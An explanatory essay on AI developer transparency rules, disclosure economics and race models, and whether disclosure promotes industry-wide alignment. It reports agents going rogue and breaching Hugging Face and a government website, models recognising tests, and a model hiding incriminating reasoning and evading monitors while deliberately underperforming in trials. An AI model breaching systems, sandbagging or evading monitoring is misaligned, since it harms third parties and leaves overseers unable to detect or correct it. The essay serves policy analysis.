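# Transparency requirements for AI developers and the alignment of their models

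## What developers disclose and what alignment means

Transparency requirements for AI developers are the laws, agreements and industry norms under which companies and open-source projects tell others how they train, test and deploy their models. Some serve familiar purposes such as protecting copyright, privacy or consumers. Many advocates have the larger aim of making models across the whole industry behave as people intend, which they believe will happen only if developers let others see their work. Whether they are right depends on what developers could disclose at each stage of a model's life and how much readers can conclude from it.

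### Alignment and broad alignment

A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching or testing it. This last condition matters because a model that behaved well only under observation would pass every test and still fail its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines alignment more loosely as a propensity to act "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Whose intentions count depends on the context.

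Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went rogue and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This was a failure of alignment, because aligned agents with the same skills would have stayed within the task.

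Another firm's models breached Hugging Face, and this would have happened even if every other developer had aligned its own models. This is why broad alignment matters, meaning that every developer whose models could do serious harm aligns them, not only the most careful developers. ITPro reports that the breach set off a wave of admissions of similar misalignment, including the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control".

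Most of these developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. But a smaller model that anyone can download and alter may also do serious harm, so broad alignment has to include open projects.

### From training data to release, and after

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly scoring of large developers, has the fullest list of what a developer could disclose during these stages. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model (34), the model itself (30) and its distribution and use (36). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can serve as an example.

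To build a model, developers first gather an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material, sometimes including dangerous knowledge. They could disclose the largest sources of each kind of data (public, licensed, taken from users, written by paid workers, generated by other models), the instructions they gave the workers, and the filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the company's alignment improvements span the composition of the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning, but it does not describe the changes.

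The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from the data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer could publish the amount of computation, the hardware, the energy used and the cost. These figures reveal little about alignment, but a law whose scope depends on a computation threshold cannot work without the computation figure.

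Post-training affects alignment much more directly. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The central document to disclose at this stage is a model specification, a statement of how the developer wants the model to behave. A reader would also want to know how the developer tried to get the model to behave that way. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) lists what such an account would contain: the datasets used for alignment, how the developer combines human raters' judgments, and how it formulates and interprets its guiding principles.

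Testing overlaps with training, because developers alternate between the two until the results satisfy them. They could disclose the risks they considered, the results, the prompts and code that would let an outsider repeat the tests, any overlap between test questions and training data, and the names of outside testers. They could also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. It also describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as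 a conversation develops. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which can change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues found that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, had become more common over the preceding year.

A company's staff may use a model before its public release, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI put Astra through what it describes as a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before using it internally. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could disclose such checks, the permissions it gives the model, and the work it assigns to the model. None of the index's 100 indicators is devoted to this stage, and Bengio and colleagues say outsiders know particularly little about it. That gap looks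 serious if some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, as Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports, citing the news site Axios. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one response, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that companies report how they use AI to develop new models.

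When releasing a model, the developer combines it with filters, a user interface and rules of use. The developer usually also publishes a system card, also called a model card, which describes the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. After release, the developer could disclose how people use the model, what changes in each update, and what goes wrong. Developers must report some failures, legally termed critical safety incidents, to the state, but each law defines the term differently.

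Other people may then modify the model. They can do so most freely with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. An open-source model also includes the code and the information about data that others need to study, change and rebuild it, though definitions differ on how much information about the data is enough. The original developer cannot recall either kind of model, and the safeguards are easier to remove. Whoever modifies the model could disclose which model they started from and what they changed. If they do not, the original system card continues to circulate as a description of the model, even though it does not account for the changes.

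### Four meanings of transparency

People use "transparency" for several different things. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, who surveyed 400 users, builders and policymakers, place downloadable parameters, research into a model's internal representations, and model cards all under that one word. For the question of alignment it pays to keep four things apart:

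- Disclosure is a developer's own statement about its models or practices, made to the public, a regulator or another party.
- Openness means handing over the model itself.
- Interpretability is the degree to which people understand a model's inner workings.
- Verification is a check of a disclosed claim by someone other than the developer, on evidence the developer cannot select alone.

The claim "the model did not deceive users in our tests" is a weak disclosure on its own. A fuller disclosure would add the number of tests, the prompts, the definition of deception, and who or what judged the answers. A reader could then notice, for example, that each test was a single question. The reader would still have to trust the developer that the tests took place as described and that it had left out no bad results.

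If a developer published its model's parameters, outsiders could write their own tests and run them on the same model the developer tested. They still would not see the developer's tests or how it trained the model, and the copy they run on their own machines would lack the commercial product's filters and monitoring.

Interpretability might reveal whether the model gave a false answer while representing the true one internally, or whether it behaved well because it had recognised a test. This is the only one of the four that goes past behaviour to its causes, and it is also the least mature: the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Developers have so far leaned on a cheaper substitute, reading the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's overview of Astra shows how far that can be trusted. Astra controls its chain of thought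 better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial trials it escaped detection while deliberately underperforming on evaluations. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from trials in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates restrictions less often overall. Even so, a clean result that rests on reading the chain of thought counts for less with Astra than it did with Sol. (It is to OpenAI's credit that anyone outside can know this. A developer's disclosure is most believable where it hurts the developer.)

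Verification would give someone other than the developer control over part of the evidence. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal material such as model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Another, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both tasks go well beyond what a reader of a system card could do. They only partly meet the definition of verification, because OpenAI gives access to only some of its internal resources and to selected models.

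Throughout alignment research, evidence that people can see is not always evidence that they can trust. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) found that nine discussed their limitations in earnest, one met the standard for disclosure, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share of verified papers could be as high as 28 per cent, but verification can hardly be the norm. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine learning conference, describes an "evidential inversion", in which the usual expectation that others can rerun the experiments behind more consequential claims is often reversed for claims about the safety of frontier models.

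### From datasheets to laws

The documents in use today grew out of concern about biased or unsuitable data in areas such as hiring and criminal justice, rather than alignment. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset creators answer questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. The paper states that a datasheet does not serve as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

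Later in 2018, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document for trained models, one to two pages long, with nine sections ranging from intended use to caveats. Its most important part was a breakdown of performance by group, such as by sex and skin type together, because commercial face recognition had failed badly for darker-skinned women and outsiders learned of this only after people complained. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and the paper did not address alignment in the present sense. It also accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and that a company need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and both allowances have lasted. The format caught on, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes its adoption on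 Hugging Face, which brought it to open developers.

The system card came next. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) wanted an overview of how a product's components interact, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced the first system card, for the ranking of posts on Instagram. In the same year, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*, used the term for a scorecard of audit results. Their definition would have made every system card a record of verification, but the developers' definition prevailed. In 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration and drew on more than 50 outside experts. It also covered alignment. A passage quoted in the forum post *GPT-4* describes how the Alignment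 Research Center, a non-profit, was given early access to test the model for power-seeking.

Governments then asked developers for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven American companies made commitments to the White House that included public reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks. Binding duties took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. *United States*, a survey of American rules by the lawyer Tam, also lists duties in New York from January 2027 and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 there were three bills before Congress that would go beyond disclosure and let the government block dangerous models.

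### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim, that there will be no broad alignment without transparency, requires different evidence from the weak form, that transparency makes broad alignment more likely.

The strong form of the claim is that broad alignment requires transparency. A single industry in which every developer capable of serious harm had aligned its models without disclosing its methods would refute it. This could conceivably happen if customers abandoned agents that misbehave, or if someone found an alignment method so cheap and useful that every company adopted it out of self-interest. No such industry exists, but no transparent industry has achieved broad alignment either, so the lack of a counterexample is weak support for the claim. Better support would be evidence that the alternatives fail, for example that secretive developers keep repeating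 mistakes others have already fixed.

It also matters who receives the information. Suppose a state licensed every frontier model after confidential inspection and all the models turned out aligned. That would refute the strong form if transparency means publication, but not if disclosure to a regulator is enough. The strong form is far easier to defend if disclosure to a regulator counts as transparency.

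Navaie comes close to the strong form by a different argument. Navaie treats alignment as a problem of proving an absence, because one must justify great confidence that no unacceptable failure will occur, and concludes that this requires full transparency of methods, along with adversarial testing and very cautious inference. The argument is persuasive about what anyone is entitled to believe, but it does not establish that undisclosed models are misaligned, since a model can be aligned without anybody being able to show it. Concluding that they are misaligned requires the further premise that developers will not reliably fix what nobody else can see. Navaie also grants that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, so even complete disclosure would leave some doubt.

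The weak form is a causal claim. It would gain support if misbehaviour fell faster among developers under a disclosure duty than among comparable developers without one, or if companies dropped a training practice after reading a rival's account of its failure. It would lose support if disclosure grew and behaviour stayed the same, or got worse because, for example, published test questions had ended up in training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against it in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, finding that many proposals on training data have a "specification gap", meaning that the disclosures they require are not the ones that would achieve their stated goals. This is evidence against badly designed rules more than against the weak form, which does not claim that every disclosure helps.

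The weak form is hard to test. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, including how much water a training run uses, so IBM's score of 95 out of 100 is not evidence that its models are better aligned than other companies' models. Records of misbehaviour come largely from the developers themselves, so a secretive company with many incidents can look safer than a candid one with few. Comparing companies on these records would therefore tend to count candour as misalignment.

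## How disclosure is meant to lead rival developers to align their models

Since nobody can yet compare candid and secretive developers fairly, the case for disclosure rests mostly on arguments about how it would work. These arguments describe four ways that one developer's disclosures could lead another to align its models. Developers could learn from each other's methods and failures. They could gain assurance that rivals will not exploit their caution. Customers, employees and the state could put pressure on developers that lag behind. Policymakers could gather evidence for rules that bind the whole industry. Each of these depends on several steps, and the step most likely to fail is different in each case.

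### Learning, assurance, pressure and evidence

Learning is the most direct route. A developer finds that some reward teaches its model to hide mistakes, publishes the finding and the fix, and rivals check their own training and adopt the fix. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, writes that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as developers do not give away much else in the process. He also suggests why outside readers might help more with safety than with capability. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a model is capable and much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. (Sharing has a cost here too, since developers who build on the same code may all end up with the same flaw.)

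Adoption is the weakest step. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A rival that reads about such a method learns how to make its model safe, but also how much business it would lose by doing so. Disclosure can therefore spread fixes through an industry if developers would lose little business by adopting them, but probably not if they would lose a lot.

Disclosure is meant to lead developers to take expensive precautions by assuring them that their rivals are doing the same. A developer might gladly spend another six months on testing if its rivals did too, yet refuse to do so alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. *Cooperating against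 Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, one obstacle was that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. For assurance to work, a developer has to be careful, report it, and convince its rivals, and those rivals have to prefer that everyone be careful over taking advantage of its caution. Convincing them is the hardest step, because careless developers can write reassuring reports too.

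Pressure on developers to align their models comes from outside the industry. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives an example of how it starts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety efforts, pointed out that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the level of security it would need if AI advanced as fast as Amodei predicted. In response to such a criticism, customers could switch suppliers, employees could raise it with management, and a regulator could open an inquiry. But they must first be able to tell a careless developer from a careful one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can. Buyers cannot evaluate aviation software for themselves, and machine learning models are even harder to explain. Buyers also don't always bear the harm, since a court that buys software to assess defendants does not suffer from its biases as the defendants do.

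The slowest way for disclosure to lead developers to align their models is by giving policymakers evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, argues that if developers reported safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, policymakers could design more targeted rules and developers could manage risks better. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* goes further, arguing that complete openness about research would "fundamentally and radically simplify" the governance of alignment, making rules easier to work out and enforce. It also objects that outside evaluators currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. The weakest step is the last one, because evidence does not align any model until a government acts on it, and governments may act too late or not at all.

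### Three proposals

Askell and colleagues rely mainly on assurance. They suggest that developers publish the principles behind their decisions, explain why they release or withhold a model, let outsiders visit their laboratories, and open individual systems to detailed scrutiny. Developers could increase their openness gradually, so that none has to risk much before the others reciprocate. Askell and colleagues do not recommend full transparency, which they think is not always necessary or sufficient for accountability. They would exempt private data and easily misused systems, for example.

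Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They agreed on transparency, and proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

- A developer would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement and keep the company anonymous.
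- It would publish its model specification.
- It would publish its safety cases, which explain why its models will pursue the intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive parts and would not need anyone's approval.
- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection.

Ball and Kokotajlo favour disclosure more for the learning, pressure and evidence it can produce than for assurance. They argue that users who know what a developer intended can recognise behaviour it did not intend, and that researchers can collect such cases to study alignment. They also argue that people deserve to know what goals developers give to systems that may run much of the economy, and that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy without knowing what companies are building.

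Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes legal requirements for only the largest developers, with possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as well as harm from "misaligned model autonomy". It would name an officer responsible for the framework, certify that it complies, and confirm before deploying a frontier model that it has implemented the framework. It would also publish a system card with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal.

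Anthropic's main reasons for its proposal are that the public and policymakers could distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and that policymakers would have evidence on whether they need further rules. In a later post on SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, Anthropic adds a reason related to assurance: a law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies. Anthropic already published documents of this kind, so its proposal would have required less of it than of companies that did not. It has since concluded, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to play a larger part.

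### How much a report has to prove

A simple game illustrates what assurance requires. Two developers each choose to be either careful or fast. Being careful means testing thoroughly and delaying a release if necessary. The payoffs below are invented.

| Payoff to a developer | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both are careful, but a careful developer with a fast rival does worst. Each developer's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that the other will be careful. A careful developer gets 4*p* on average, and a fast one gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3.

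Askell and colleagues generalise the condition and derive from it five factors that favour cooperation. Developers are more likely to be careful if they trust each other more, gain more from mutual care, lose less when only they are careful, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more when everyone is careless. Disclosure most directly affects how much developers trust each other.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is as likely to be careful as not. Since 1/2 is less than the 2/3 needed to justify being careful, it chooses speed, and a rival who reasons the same way does too. Both get 2, although both wanted 4. Now suppose the rival publishes a report in which it claims to be careful. A careful rival always publishes such a report, and a careless one does so with probability *e*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a rival with a report is careful is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*e*), or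 1/(1 + *e*). This is above 2/3 only if *e* is below 1/2.

This standard is lenient, since the reports would still make care worthwhile even if almost half of all careless developers published false ones. But for a more suspicious developer, who started from a probability of 1/4 rather than 1/2, *e* would have to be below 1/6.

Careless developers have a motive to publish false reports. A fast developer earns 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival is fast, so it wants to look careful. Without audits or penalties for lying, *e* could easily be close to 1, and then a report is no evidence of care. This is why Anthropic's proposed ban on false statements matters, perhaps more than the documents themselves. Between hostile states, even a legal ban would achieve little. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* therefore seeks a "trustless" agreement between the United States and China, and raises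 the question of who would need real-time access to data centres to be confident about what happens inside them.

Honest reports can also make developers less careful. If the developer had initially put the probability that its rival was careful at 3/4, it would have been careful without any report. With honest reports, it would learn in one case out of four that its rival is careless, and would then prioritize speed instead. Disclosure makes this developer better off but the industry less careful, unless the prospect of exposure persuades the rival to be careful.

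If exploiting a careful rival earns a developer 5 instead of 3, being fast earns 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however large *p* is. Even a developer that is certain its rival is careful will be fast, so no report can help. A fine of 4/3 on every fast developer would bring the threshold back to 2/3, and reports would matter again. If the authorities caught only half of the fast developers, the fine would have to be twice as large. Disclosure could still help the authorities catch more of them.

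Other industries offer some support for combining reports with penalties. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, one for nuclear power plants and one for chemical companies. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. Rewards might also work. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a country that lags behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

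The number of rivals also matters. If a developer has five rivals that decide independently, and being careful is worthwhile only when all five are careful, each must be careful with a probability of about 0.92, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about 2/3. If the developer starts from a probability of 1/2 for each rival, *e* would have to be below about 0.08. A single serious competitor that publishes nothing could undo the reassurance from the other four, which is a problem for any law that exempts some competitors.

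### Why developers do not disclose everything voluntarily

According to a well-known result in economics, no law should be needed to make developers disclose. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that if sellers can prove how good their products are, nearly all of them will, because buyers assume the worst about those who stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

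In a simple example, five developers have models with safety levels of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the safety level they expect. Buyers know these five levels but not which developer has which. If no developer discloses its level, buyers expect the average, 60. The developers at 80 and 100 can charge more by proving their levels, so they do. The average among the other three is 40, so the developer at 60 now gains by disclosing. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer at 40 discloses as well. Only the developer at 20 stays silent, and buyers can infer its level.

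Frontier developers do not behave like this. Ball and Kokotajlo observed in TIME that the largest companies, unlike in the past, rarely publish their most advanced research. The result depends on assumptions that fit AI badly.

Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. This is reasonable when buyers can check a claim, as they can by weighing a bag of apples, but they can seldom check a claim about how a company trained its model. If a developer with a poorly aligned model can claim without consequences that it is well aligned, buyers learn nothing from either claims or silence.

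They also assume that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Askell and colleagues do not discuss unravelling, but they argue that even insiders may find it extremely difficult to measure the safety of an AI system. If some developers do not know their own level, bad developers can more easily stay silent. Suppose the example also includes five developers that have not tested their models and whose expected level is 60. Once the developers at 60, 80 and 100 have proved their levels, the silent group consists of the untested five and the two worst, with an average of about 51. The developers at 20 and 40 would both lose by disclosing, so they stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from developers that have not run the tests.

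Disclosure must also cost little or nothing. If it costs 25 in the original example, only the developers at 80 and 100 still disclose. For an AI company, the drawbacks of disclosing include legal exposure and help to competitors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which firms decide whether to disclose that they have completed the first stage. Under uncertainty, knowledge can spill over to the rival only if a firm completes that stage early in the race.

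Finally, buyers have to care about a quality and notice when a developer doesn't disclose it. Many will care much more about whether a model does their work well than about whether it might help a stranger attack a power station. A developer can therefore disclose a lot about reliability and nothing about the risk of such attacks without losing many customers.

Disclosure laws can be seen as attempts to supply the missing conditions. A ban on false statements exposes developers who lie to penalties, a duty to test stops them from pleading ignorance, and a common format makes omissions easier to notice. But no disclosure law makes customers care about harm to strangers, so pressure over the worst risks would have to come largely from employees and the state.

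### When information makes a race more dangerous

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that developers will behave better, or at least no worse, if they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which this knowledge can make them behave worse.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's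 success as no better than a disaster.

If the maximum capability is low, a team can overtake a more skilful rival by skimping on safety, but this rarely changes the outcome when the maximum is high, because differences in skill then usually decide the race.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk. A small cut in safety would make a team slightly more likely to win, but it would also put at risk the half of races it would have won anyway. These two effects balance at full safety.

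If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The weaker team takes more risks, but the stronger one still wins. The winner's capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams' capabilities are public, their safety choices depend on the gap between them. The team behind gets nothing from its rival's success, so it would abandon all precautions if that let it win. The leader can prevent the other team from winning this way only by keeping its own safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 42 per cent.

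The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams in this case and two others, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

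Complete ignorance is safest in every column, but it is hardly an option, since companies test their own models. The realistic choice is between the second and third rows, and in the model, public information is safer than secrecy when enmity and the maximum capability are both low. The objection therefore shows only that disclosing capabilities can increase the danger, not that it always does.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. It adds luck, governed by a parameter called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a team that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 65 per cent of the time, and as decisiveness rises without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are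 close cut safety drastically. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, which means above 6 in the case the paper plots.

The paper gives historical examples of both effects. Secrecy worsened the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles and rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Publicity also worsened the race to launch a satellite. President Eisenhower had given the American programme a low priority until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957 and showed how close the two countries were. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

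It is unclear which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, as much of the work on frontier models seems to be. But the race between AI companies may have no fixed end, so that a small lead this year does not settle who wins. It is also uncertain how laggards would behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in its experiment, falling behind itself led to unsafe development.

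A more basic limitation of these two race models is that teams choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot slow down together, watch each other, and speed up again if someone cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, pacing, in which firms hold back while safety research catches up, is an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate risk, firms may race or pace depending on what they expect of each other, much as in the assurance game.

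Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

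The models differ on the effect of capability information because they make different assumptions about how developers make choices. If developers make one irreversible choice, knowing that a rival is close gives them a motive to cut corners, but if they can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge helps deter cheating by letting them punish it. The second situation looks more like the present industry, in which companies release AI models every few months. That may change near the end of a race, if a company expects the next model to give it a lasting advantage.

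### Disclosing practices instead of capabilities

One answer to Armstrong and colleagues would be for developers to disclose how they train and test their models but not how capable the models are. Bostrom supports a similar distinction. He welcomes openness about safety techniques and, in general, about values, goals and governance. He considers openness about capabilities mixed, because it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. Openness about science and source code worries him most, because it would narrow the gap between competitors. A leader that needed six months to finish its safety work might then have to give up its lead.

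By this standard, most of the measures Ball and Kokotajlo propose are fairly safe. A model specification, for example, reveals what a developer wants from its model but little about how capable the model is. Their proposal that developers announce new capabilities is less safe. Making the announcements anonymous would not entirely solve the problem, since every company would still learn that some rival had got ahead, without knowing which one or by how much.

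It is hard, though, to disclose safety practices without also revealing capabilities. A developer that announces stricter precautions under its safety framework also reveals that its model has probably crossed a capability threshold. A safety case for an unreleased model has to explain what the model could do. The same problem arises in the race model's example with private information, where each team's safety level is half its capability. Anyone who learned that a team had chosen a safety level of 0.6 would know that its capability was 1.2.

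A better reply is that disclosing practices and goals might reduce enmity. Bostrom argues that competitors have less reason to compromise on safety if they expect to benefit from a rival's success, and openness about values and governance could help create that expectation. In the table, moving from private to public information at an enmity of 1 raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. If the same disclosures also reduced enmity to 0.5, the risk would be 23 per cent, below the original 33. Whether disclosure would reduce enmity that much is unknown, and a report that revealed a rival to be reckless would presumably increase it.

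Keeping capabilities secret also has a drawback if Fudenberg and Koh are right. Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are doing so, and they cannot learn this from a description of testing procedures. A regulator could receive the capability information in confidence and confirm only that each company is keeping to the agreed pace. This would protect companies from some of the dangers of a close race, but they would have to trust the regulator instead of their rivals.

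## What laws and agreements require developers to disclose, and to whom

The laws now in force require developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to regulators. In general, the three American states that regulate frontier models require developers to publish accounts of their safety practices and to file confidential reports on incidents and internal use. The European Union relies more heavily on confidential documents. None of the three state laws sets a standard of behaviour that a model must meet, so any broad alignment they lead to will come from what people do with the information.

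### Why California replaced controls with disclosure

California first tried to control frontier models more directly, through a bill called SB 1047. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely if it passed certain risk thresholds. It would also have placed duties on auditors and required operators of computing clusters to know who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found this too burdensome.

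When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, says he vetoed the bill because it was too broad and not focused enough on risk.

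Neither account explains the successor, SB 53, very well. It also applies only to models above a computing threshold, so it has the gap that Newsom complained about. CSIS notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers, but the legislature dropped this. CSIS also finds a pattern across the states that offers a more convincing explanation. The most demanding proposals failed, and those that resembled existing company practice became law. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. Similarly, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the final act contains no such bar.

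There was also an argument for disclosure on its merits. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended an approach called "trust but verify". SB 53 adopts key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, explains the reasoning. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers use the findings when they write the next law.

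AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The report comes from the opposite end of the political spectrum to most advocates of regulation.

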